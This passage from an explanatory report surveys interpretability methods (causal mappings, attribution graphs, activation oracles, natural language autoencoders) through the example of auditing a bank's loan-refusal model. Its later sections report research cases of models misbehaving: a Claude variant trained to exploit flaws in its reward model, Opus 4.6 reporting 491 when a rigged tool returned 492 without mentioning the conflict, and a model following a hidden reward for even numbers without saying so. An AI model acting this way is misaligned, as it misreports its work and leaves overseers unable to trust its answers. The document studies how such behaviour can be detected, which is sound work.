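The researcher in the example had to find "the activations that supposedly stand for debt" before she could overwrite them. A concept is usually spread over many neurons, so researchers often train a mapping that re-expresses the activations in new coordinates, until swapping values in one of those coordinates has the effect that the small model predicts. The mapping may then perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

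Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the mapping, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task. The proof's main assumptions are that the network's layers keep all the information about the input and that every layer can still lead to every output. A powerful enough mapping can then, in effect, recover both inputs from the activations, compute the small model's answer, and write in activations that produce it.

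Their experiments went beyond the proof by testing networks that could not do the task. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". They compared the networks with a small model that had one variable for the order of the names. With a flexible mapping between the two, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on language models whose weights were still random. Because those models had not learned anything, the match was not evidence of how they worked.

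Philosophers have known a version of this problem for decades. According to what they call triviality arguments, almost any physical system can count as carrying out almost any computation if any mapping is allowed. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that there must be limits on which mappings count, and argue that the best place to look for them is in generalisation and prediction. Experiments by Sutter and colleagues give this some support. Their mappings worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with names that had not appeared in training. The bank should therefore test a mapping fitted to mortgage applications from one region on applications that differ in more than the details. It should also run the same search on an untrained copy of the model, and distrust the method if the copy scores just as well.

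Another reply is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations, which are too simple to solve the task themselves. The proof that anything can match anything does not cover linear mappings, and in the experiments their accuracy followed the model's real ability more closely as training went on. However, networks may store some concepts in ways that no linear mapping can find.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that linear mappings can also mislead. Suppose one direction in a model's activations separates two kinds of input, and an unrelated direction pushes the output one way or the other. A linear mapping can combine the two, so that swapping the input property appears to control the output even though the model never connects them. In one experiment, they made a language model appear to choose between "is" and "are" according to whether the subject of the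 sentence was a man or a woman.

That example was deliberately absurd, but researchers had seriously proposed the other explanation that Sutter and colleagues tested. Under this explanation, Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, computes a variable for carrying the one when it adds two-digit numbers. They found a mapping that appeared to control this variable, so that removing the carry from 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. When they deleted the two dimensions that the mapping used, the model's accuracy at addition only fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model barely needed those dimensions, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. They conclude that passing the swap test is necessary for an account to be true, but not sufficient.

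The same doubt applies to the steering experiment by Tripathy and Buckmann, in which adding a direction associated with Black names turned approvals into refusals. That direction separates applicants by name, but at up to forty times its normal strength it may also push the model towards refusal for unrelated reasons. The experiment shows that the direction can change decisions, but not how much the model uses it on ordinary applications.

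### The unexplained remainder

Even a true explanation leaves something out, and the missing part may have decided the outcome. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026), by an independent researcher, gives a small example from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on a similar task of completing a sentence with the right name. Munigety found fifteen features that each responded strongly to one particular name, so they looked like an obvious explanation of how the model picked its answer. Removing one of them lowered the matching name's score by about 0.7, compared with an average lead of 3.73 for the correct name over the wrong one. But with all fifteen removed, the model still got 98% of the prompts right.

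The fifteen features accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activations, while the full set from the sparse autoencoder accounted for 99.7%. Even 99.7% coverage doesn't establish that an explanation is safe to rely on, because variation in the activations is not the same as influence on the decision. Among the fifteen, the features that responded most selectively to what they were named for tended to have less effect on the output. These results come from one small model on one simple task, so the percentages may not carry over to a commercial model.

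For a loan, the remainder can be put in terms of the margin, the score for approval minus the score for refusal. Assume for simplicity that the influences on it just add up:

| Applicant | Debt | Income | Remainder | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | −2.0 | +0.5 | −0.2 | −1.7 | Refuse |
| Dina | −0.6 | +0.7 | −0.2 | −0.1 | Refuse |

The remainder is the same size for both women. Carla's debt and income are enough to explain her refusal. Dina would have been approved on debt and income alone, so something outside the account caused her refusal. A method that leaves out a little of every decision is therefore least reliable in borderline cases, where a forbidden reason is also most likely to change the outcome.

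Even a small remainder like Carla's can contain a factor that decided the outcome. Her −0.2 could be the sum of −2.0 for her religion and +1.8 for a long record of paying on time. Without the penalty for religion, her margin would have been +0.3 and she would have got the loan. The bank knows the total margin exactly, so it can calculate the size of the remainder, but it has to test separately for what the remainder contains.

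### What a partial account must show

An explanation of a single decision has to show that the reasons it gives were enough to produce the result. Carla's letter gives her debt as the reason. If the bank lowers her debt and the model still refuses her, the letter is wrong. If the model approves her, the bank should keep her real debt and income and replace everything else with details from many other applicants. If the model refuses nearly all of these versions, her debt and income were enough, and the bank has learned this without guessing which other influences to look for. It should still change her religion on its own, because a decision can have more than one cause, as Carla's did when a good payment record hid the penalty.

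The bank can do much of this by editing the application and running the model again. If the supposed reason is not a separate piece of text, but an impression from her letter that she is unreliable, for example, the bank needs to intervene on the activations. Those tests are only as reliable as the mapping. If the activations labelled "debt" also carry information about religion, keeping them fixed also keeps the information about her religion fixed.

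To explain a class of decisions, such as all refusals for debt, the bank has to fix the small model and the mapping in advance and test them on fresh applications. If n tests show no mismatch, the rule of three puts the explanation's error rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The sample has to include enough people from each group that might be treated differently, since an explanation could be right for almost everyone and wrong for most members of one small religious group. The bank also needs a way to tell whether an incoming application belongs to the class.

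A partial account would need to limit the effect of everything it leaves out, for every possible application, before it could support a guarantee. A sample of applications can't establish that limit, however large it is. The bank could instead delete every mention of religion before the model reads the file, which would remove the most direct way for religion to affect the decision. But names, addresses or a letter that explains a missed payment by the cost of a pilgrimage could still reveal the applicant's religion.

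## Tracing one decision through the model's features

Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant whose letter says she missed a payment because of the cost of a pilgrimage. The model may have counted the missed payment against her, or the pilgrimage, or both. One way to investigate is with an attribution graph, which traces the influence of each part of her file through the model's layers to the decision. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. The companion paper by Lindsey and colleagues, which contains the Dallas example, applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

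### A substitute made of features

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder that turns an activation into a list of feature strengths and a decoder that rebuilds the activation from that list. Training reduces both the error in the rebuilt activation and a penalty for using features. The list doesn't show how the features at one layer led to those at the next, because the MLP neurons in between still compute that step.

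A transcoder has the same two halves but learns a different task. It takes what goes into an MLP layer and predicts what comes out, so it can replace the layer. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. For the third layer, for example,

a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃)

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

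x₃ is the activation that enters layer 3, and the encoder E₃ is a matrix that turns it into one number per feature. JumpReLU sets every number below a learned threshold to zero, which leaves a₃, the list of feature strengths. Each D is a decoder matrix. For example, D₁₃ turns the features of layer 1 into their contribution to the output of layer 3. The sum ŷ₃ is the transcoder's prediction of that output. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

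Letting features contribute to many layers makes the explanation shorter. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the puzzle "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph included a chain of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen. A cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer. But the longer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features alternately strengthening each other, and the shorter graph lost this interaction. If the real model works that way, the shorter graph is easier to read but less accurate.

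### The effect of one feature on another

Replacing every MLP layer with the transcoder's predictions gives a substitute model, and on its own it is a rough copy. In tests on a small 18-layer model, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. (The researchers had left out easy prompts, on which the original was more than 80% confident.)

They therefore correct the substitute for each prompt they study. At every layer they add an error term, the difference between the transcoder's prediction and the real output. They also freeze the attention patterns and a rescaling step called normalisation at their values from the real run. The attention patterns set how much each token draws on each earlier one. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the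 substitute and the model work in the same way.

With those parts frozen, the direct effects of features on one another simply add up. The effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the strength of the source on this prompt, and w(s→t) is the weight, or how much each unit of that strength adds to the target's input. The weight comes from

w(s→t) = Σ d(s,ℓ) · J(ℓ) · e(t)

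where d(s,ℓ) is the direction that the source adds at layer ℓ, and e(t) is the direction that the target responds to. J(ℓ) is a matrix that describes how the frozen model carries a change at layer ℓ forward to the target's layer and token. The sum, Σ, runs over every layer from the source's own to the one just before the target's. A source can also be a token of the prompt or an error term, and a target can be one of the output scores.

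Suppose the bank's model has a feature for "risky borrower", with these inputs:

| Source | Strength | Weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayments take half of income | 4.0 | +0.5 | +2.0 |
| Missed payment | 3.0 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Ten years in the same job | 2.0 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Error term | | | +0.3 |
| Total | | | +2.0 |

If the feature's threshold is 1.5, it is active at a strength of 2.0. Without the missed payment, the total would be 1.1 and the feature would switch off. The effects add up exactly only before the threshold is applied, so a modest effect can decide whether a feature is active.

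### Pruning and grouping

Each feature, token, error term and output score is a node in the graph, and each effect is an edge between two nodes. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph by estimating how much each node influences the output. They convert each node's incoming effects to shares of the total, ignoring their signs, and multiply the shares along each path. If debt supplies half of the input to "risky borrower", which supplies 40% of the input to "refuse", that path's share is 20%. They then add up the shares of all the paths from a node to the output to get its influence, and remove the nodes with the least influence.

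Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behaviour explained. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for. The score fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

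A person then sorts the remaining features into a few groups, called supernodes, and labels each group. This step produces a high-level reason from many features, which are usually narrower than the concepts people reason with. For example, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. A person who wants a "say 'during'" supernode therefore has to combine several narrower features.

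The researchers grouped features by their own judgement. In a prompt about an acronym, they grouped three features that responded to "digital" in different contexts, because all that mattered there was that the word begins with D. They tried several automatic methods, but none covered every grouping they needed. They did not measure how coherent their groups were, and left readers to judge. Labels can also be wrong. Even in addition, where the team could check a feature against every pair of two-digit numbers, they at first labelled a feature "the sum ends in 5" when it actually represented "6 plus 9".

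A grouping error could hide the influence of an applicant's religion from the bank. Suppose one feature responds to loan repayments and another to regular donations to a church or mosque. An analyst might reasonably group both as "monthly commitments". The refusal letter would then cite the applicant's commitments, and nobody would notice that part of the effect came from her religion.

The last step is to test the graph on the original model by suppressing a group of features or swapping it for another. Researchers usually suppress a group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal strength. The method fixes the activations up to a chosen layer, so some effects on other features match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. They also chose their labels and groups before they ran the tests.

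### Dallas, rabbits and a diagnosis

Claude 3.5 Haiku could have answered "Austin" to the question about Dallas by working out the state first, or by using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in the graph, one through "Texas" and one directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". A group of features labelled "say a capital" also raised the score of "Austin".

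When the researchers suppressed "Dallas", the "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" nearly unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model answer with something other than a capital. The swap that produced "Sacramento" used California features taken from the same question asked about Oakland. Swaps to places that are not American states also worked, but some needed a stronger intervention. These results are good evidence that the model used Texas as a middle step, but they don't establish how much the direct connection contributed to the answer.

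The rhyming example shows that a graph can contradict its makers' expectations. The model completed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began. The researchers had expected the model to choose each word as it came and find a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word 70% of the time. Adding them at any other token had no effect.

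They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model does not always plan its rhymes, or the transcoder had no features for the planned words.

A graph explains one output token, but in the poem the model had chosen its rhyme several tokens before writing it. If the bank lets its model write a paragraph before recommending approval or refusal, a graph of the final word might lead back only to that paragraph. The bank would then need more graphs to find out why the model wrote the paragraph.

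Lindsey and colleagues' medical example is the closest to the bank's problem, because several facts point to a judgement that the prompt doesn't state. The prompt describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. When asked which one other symptom to check for, the model suggests "visual disturbances". That symptom fits preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that the prompt doesn't mention.

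The graph contained a group of preeclampsia features between her symptoms and the answer. Pregnancy contributed most to that group, followed by blood pressure and then the other facts. A smaller group represented disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia group, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders. The method thus produced a ranked list of the facts behind a hidden judgement and a test of whether the judgement mattered, which is very close to what a lender needs for a refusal letter.

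That was a textbook case. In a less clear-cut example, a 45-year-old man has fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggests asking about chest pain. The question is useful because it helps distinguish heart failure from acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. The graph contained features for both conditions, but his symptoms gave only weak input to those for acute coronary syndrome. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had compared the two conditions or had asked about chest pain for some other reason. They warn that such examples do not justify trusting a model's medical answers without a human expert. Many of the bank's applications will be more like this example than the textbook case.

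### What the graph leaves out

These examples come from the roughly one in four prompts on which the method gave satisfying insight, and even their graphs are incomplete. Ameisen and colleagues use a stricter replacement score, which measures the share of the influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the words of the prompt. One representative graph scored 0.61, so about 39% of the influence began in error terms, which nobody can interpret. The equivalent graph with a separate transcoder for each layer scored 0.37.

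Error terms can make up most of a graph when the text is unusual. In one test, the model refused a request for password-stealing software written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to its source. Some letters in loan applications contain many spelling mistakes or mix two languages, though they will rarely be as garbled as that request. If those letters also produce large error terms, the bank's explanations would be worst for applicants who write the least standard English.

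Because the method freezes the attention patterns, the graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this made their graphs "essentially useless". For example, when asked what year World War II ended and given three dates marked A, B and C, the model correctly chose B. The graph traced this answer to features that respond to text following "(B)", but did not show how the model knew that 1945 was right.

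The loan study by Tripathy and Buckmann used the same format, with "A" for approve and "B" for deny. A graph of a denial might trace the answer "B" to the option marked B and leave out the applicant's debt. Asking the model to answer "approve" or "deny" instead might help, but the crucial step could still depend on attention.

The graphs also show only active features, although a decision can depend on an inactive one. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and recognising a name can suppress them. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it answers "Basketball", but for the invented Michael Batkin it replies that it doesn't know. To explain the answer about Jordan, the researchers had to compare the two prompts and find which features had become inactive. Similarly, a model might refuse an applicant a loan because a "reliable payer" feature failed to become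 active. To find this out, the bank would have to compare her graph with that of a similar applicant who was approved.

The connections that the graph does show may also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked the effects in exactly the right order. When they changed activations in both the substitute and the real model, the results were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graph is therefore accurate enough to help choose which tests to run, but it would need testing before the bank could use it as an explanation.

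Tracing a decision also takes a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words, by Anthropic's estimate, and a loan file may run to thousands. Even at two hours each, explaining the bank's 300,000 refusals would take 600,000 hours, or a year's work for about 360 people.

### Progress since the first graphs

Researchers outside Anthropic can now make these graphs for models whose weights are public. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a free library, *circuit-tracer*, which computes and displays the graph and lets users change features to test it. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is another open library for cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the method to models that also process images, though human experts still worked out the final diagram.

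Grouping has changed the most. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to group features. It describes each feature from texts that activate it, sorts the descriptions into groups, and merges or drops groups in a final pass. On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, it found a group for the middle step in 97. In two of the other three, it missed features that were in the graph, and in the third, the pruned graph had no features for that step. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling their strength raised it.

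Grouping the features cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a fuller one. At those prices, grouping the features for all 300,000 refusals would cost between $15,000 and $180,000. Loan files would probably cost more, because the cost rises with the number of features. Still, this largely removes the objection that grouping takes too many people.

The study doesn't show that the groups would be right for a loan decision. Patel and colleagues worked with one small model, Gemma-2-2B, and they knew the middle step of each of their 100 questions in advance. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier work had found. They also compared the automatic groups with human ones on 15 graphs by asking a language model to pick out which of ten features belonged to a given group. The model succeeded 67% of the time for the human groups and 81%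 to 83% for automatic groups of similar size. This tests whether a label fits the features in its group, which it can do even if the group had little to do with the decision.

Their method also uses only descriptions of the features, not the connections between them. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead groups parts of the model by which prompt words affect them and which outputs they promote, then has a language model label the groups. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) groups features by how they respond to a set of related prompts. Either approach might separate features for loan repayments from features for religious donations, since these respond to different words, but only if the grouping is fine enough.

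*Circuit-Diff* (2026) describes a method that comes closer to meeting the bank's needs. It edits a fact in the prompt and looks for features whose role in the graph changes. The bank could replace the pilgrimage with a family holiday and compare the two graphs, which would point it to the features that matter for that question.

Progress on the error terms has been slower. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained a cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. Earlier cross-layer transcoders controlled the number of active features indirectly, through a penalty. The new one keeps the 360 strongest features on each token and learns during training how to divide them among the model's 36 layers. It left 27.1% of the variation in the MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 32.2% for the earlier approach, and produced more complete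 graphs.

The transcoder explains the middle layers less well than the average suggests. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer the same number of features, more than 40% of the variation in layers 15 to 19 remained unexplained, and their new method reduced this by less than two percentage points. Ameisen and colleagues found that abstract features are common in middle layers, while features in early layers mostly respond to particular words and those in late layers promote particular outputs. An abstract impression such as "unreliable" may therefore be represented in the layers that the transcoder explains worst.

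*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) simplifies attention by training the model further. In GPT-2, this made attention sparse, so most possible connections between tokens had no effect. The retrained model needed about a sixteenth as many pairs of tokens as the original to account for 90% of the influence between features, and a graph took minutes instead of hours to compute. If this works on larger models, the bank would have to use the retrained model for its decisions, since a graph of that model might not explain the original. It would also have to check that the retraining did not make the decisions worse.

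### What a loan officer could do with a graph

For the applicant who mentioned a pilgrimage, a good graph might show "missed payment" and "high repayments" leading to "risky borrower", with a smaller effect from a group of features labelled "religious travel". The loan officer would then have a list of possible reasons for the refusal and a specific suspicion to test. She could replace the pilgrimage with a holiday of the same cost, run the application again and see whether the refusal stands.

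The religious group's effect is small, but she shouldn't dismiss it for that reason. Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of Claude that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The features for the flaws contributed less than ordinary cooking features, and only weakly, but suppressing the flaw features changed the answer to "vegetables". Suppression pushes features below zero, so it may exaggerate their normal role. Even so, a letter that listed only the largest effects could omit one that changed the outcome.

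A graph with no group of religion-related features would not rule out religion's influence, which might be in an error term, the frozen attention patterns, or a group with a harmless name. The officer also could not assume that a group of features has the same effect in the next application. Munigety found in GPT-2 small that new names or rewording could greatly weaken the features' effect on the output, even when the features still responded as before.

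A graph is most useful for finding influences that nobody has thought to test for, such as an employer's name or the tone of a letter. The officer can then test any influence found this way, just as with the pilgrimage.

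## Translating a model's internal states into words

A loan officer using an attribution graph has hundreds of features to label, group and test. A quicker approach is to train a second language model to take an activation as input and describe its contents in ordinary English. The officer could then pick the activation that produces the scores for approval and refusal, at the last token of the application, and read a paragraph about it. This is much easier than reading a graph, but language models can write fluent paragraphs that are false.

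### Putting questions to an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs from copies of the models they wanted to study. The oracle's prompt contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and a placeholder token for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the activation to whatever the oracle has computed at the placeholder:

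h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

h is the oracle's own activation, v is the activation from the model under study, and the double bars stand for length. The formula keeps the direction of v but gives it the length of h, so activations from different sources have a similar strength. The oracle then writes an answer without seeing the original text.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, a model received instructions, such as to act like a pirate, and the oracle had to answer questions about them from the model's activations. In the second, the oracle had to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the third, it had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations. The third kind needs no human labels because the text contains the answers.

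They then tested whether the oracles could recover information that was nowhere in the text. Some models played a version of the game Taboo, in which the model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. Other models had learned facts about 100 invented people. The oracles were asked to state a fact about a person, such as their favourite food, from the activations for a sentence that gave only the person's name. The oracles were correct about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These results are impressive because the oracles had not been trained on activations from models like these, but most of the answers were wrong.

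The oracles also answer when they have little information, because their training did not teach them to express uncertainty. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reduced the problem by asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. On their version of the Taboo test, this raised the share of answers that were correct from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of cases with an answer. If the same figures held for the bank's 300,000 refusals, about 58,000 applicants would get an explanation, and about 3,300 of those would be false.

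Another difficulty is what Bauer and colleagues call text inversion. An oracle may work out the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, as anyone who had read the text could. If the bank asks whether religion influenced a refusal, the oracle might recover the word "pilgrimage" in the letter from the activation and guess "yes" without evidence that religion affected the decision.

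The form of the question also affects an oracle's answers. Bauer and colleagues found that some oracles say "No" to almost anything. On a test for flattery, one was right only half the time, no better than chance. But ranking cases by the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" put a true case above a false one 83% of the time, so the activations did contain the information. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports asking an oracle whether a model believed it was in an evaluation or in real use, with the two options in both orders, and averaging the results in case the oracle favoured whichever option came last.

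### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a question, so it doesn't depend on someone thinking of the right one, as an oracle does. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They argue that an unprompted description is better evidence, because a question gives the oracle a cue it can use to invent an answer.

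An NLA consists of two models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only that description and tries to rebuild the activation. It keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, which was usually about two-thirds of the way through for the Claude models.

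The two models train together to make the reconstruction loss, L, as small as possible:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the real activation, scaled to a length of 1, and ĥ is the reconstructor's version. The loss is hard to interpret by itself, so the researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average of all the activations. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. For example, if guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 0.50, and the reconstructor gets this down to 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70.

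At first the verbaliser wrote nonsense, because it had never been given an activation in place of a token. The researchers therefore used summaries to give both models a warm start. They cut off texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model would need to keep track of at each point to predict what came next. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

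Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. In this stage, the verbaliser described new activations without any supplied summaries, and it received a higher reward the more closely the reconstructor reproduced the original activations from its descriptions. The reconstructor was trained on the same descriptions at the same time to make its reconstructions more accurate.

### What the training rewards

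The reward depends only on the rebuilt activation, so it doesn't require the description to be true. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "Denmark" whenever an applicant had too much debt, and the reconstructor learned to turn "Denmark" back into the direction for debt. The reconstruction would be perfect, but a loan officer reading the description would learn nothing about the applicant's debt. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that the text describes it correctly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say much the same about their own objective. The reconstruction score is still the main criterion NLA users apply, according to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026).

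The warm start gets the verbaliser writing ordinary English, and a penalty discourages it from drifting too far. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The researchers tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information is in the meaning of the words. This doesn't rule out a code like "Denmark", which would survive translation, but a verbaliser that relied on such a code would make many obviously false claims about the text.

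A verbaliser could also earn a high reward by copying the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained one version that took the activations of twelve consecutive tokens as input. Its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor that was given only the last twelve tokens of the text, instead of a description, reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA can therefore get a respectable score largely by repeating the text the model has just processed. For the bank, the resulting paragraph would repeat the end of the application form.

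### The tool that returned 492

While testing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes ignored surprising tool outputs. In one test, a user gave it a simple arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the disagreement, although its instructions told it to report results accurately.

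The transcript alone does not show whether the model misread the tool's output, redid the sum after seeing it, or set out to hide the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and went back to that answer instead of using the tool's. They also referred to deception and to an incorrect answer, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

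They checked this with an attribution graph. Features for "ends with 91" were active across the original problem before the tool returned anything. When the model wrote its answer, it drew on both these features and an "ends in 92" feature at the tool's output, but more strongly on the "ends with 91" features.

The graph supports the NLA's account of where 491 came from. It is much weaker evidence about deception, because features for the last two digits of a number don't show whether the model was trying to hide anything. A bank would have the same problem if its model requested an applicant's score from a credit bureau and then used a different number. The bank could confirm where the number came from, but it would still have to rely on the wording of the NLA's descriptions to judge whether the model had concealed the change.

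NLAs are particularly useful when nobody knows what to ask. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message written entirely in English. The message mentioned vodka, but the NLA descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". The descriptions suggested that the model had settled on Russian as the user's first language. The researchers then suspected a fault in the training data, and later found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

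These guesses should worry a lender, which is also barred from discriminating by national origin. Bazzani and Mossing found that a model's activations can contain such a guess even when the model can't report it. They gave Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, English essays by speakers of nine different native languages and asked it to identify each writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essay. A lender could therefore ask its model about an applicant's origins, get a poor answer, and wrongly conclude that the model had no information about them.

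### Editing the explanation

An activation can contain information that the model never uses. The reconstructor makes it possible to test for this, because it turns any description, including an edited one, into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the rhyme about the carrot and the starving rabbit. They took the NLA description of Opus 4.6's activation at the line break and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran both versions through the reconstructor, R, and took the difference:

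Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

They added Δ at various strengths to the model's real activation at the line break. Using the difference largely cancels out errors that the reconstructor makes on both versions.

When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one that ended with a note that the humour was intentional. Replacing the whole activation with the edited version, instead of adding the difference, did not change the rhyme.

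A simpler explanation for the successes is that the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the push may have made the model more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it had a plan. The researchers' second experiment avoids this problem. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they edited the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty, it gave odd numbers more often than after a push in a random direction. This is better evidence, but the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

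The bank could use such edits where it can't change the application itself. If an NLA describes an applicant as "unreliable", an impression the model formed from her whole letter, the officer could change the word to "dependable" and see whether the refusal becomes an approval. If it does, that is some evidence that the impression mattered. If it doesn't, the officer has learned very little, because these edits work only half the time and this one may have failed.

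### False claims

NLA descriptions often contain confabulations, which are fluent but false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, check the NLA's claims about those texts. A substantial share of the claims were false, and this share stayed roughly constant during training even though the reconstructions improved.

The NLA's claims about the theme of a text were more reliable than its claims about details. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, it named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims that also appeared in the descriptions of earlier tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers also deleted claims one at a time. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to show whether an individual claim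 was true.

The bank could apply the same rules and take "heavy debts" seriously if it comes up at eight of the last ten tokens, but discount a missed payment of $412 in March that is mentioned only once. Themes may even be enough for a refusal letter, since Regulation B requires only the main factors. But repetition isn't independent confirmation, because the same verbaliser reads ten neighbouring activations with much the same contents and can make the same mistake on each.

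All these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. Claims about the model's internal state, such as that it "suspected the applicant of hiding something", can't be checked this way. The verbaliser may also add inferences. If an activation contains "pilgrimage" and the verbaliser writes "devout applicant", the connection may have come from the verbaliser rather than the bank's model.

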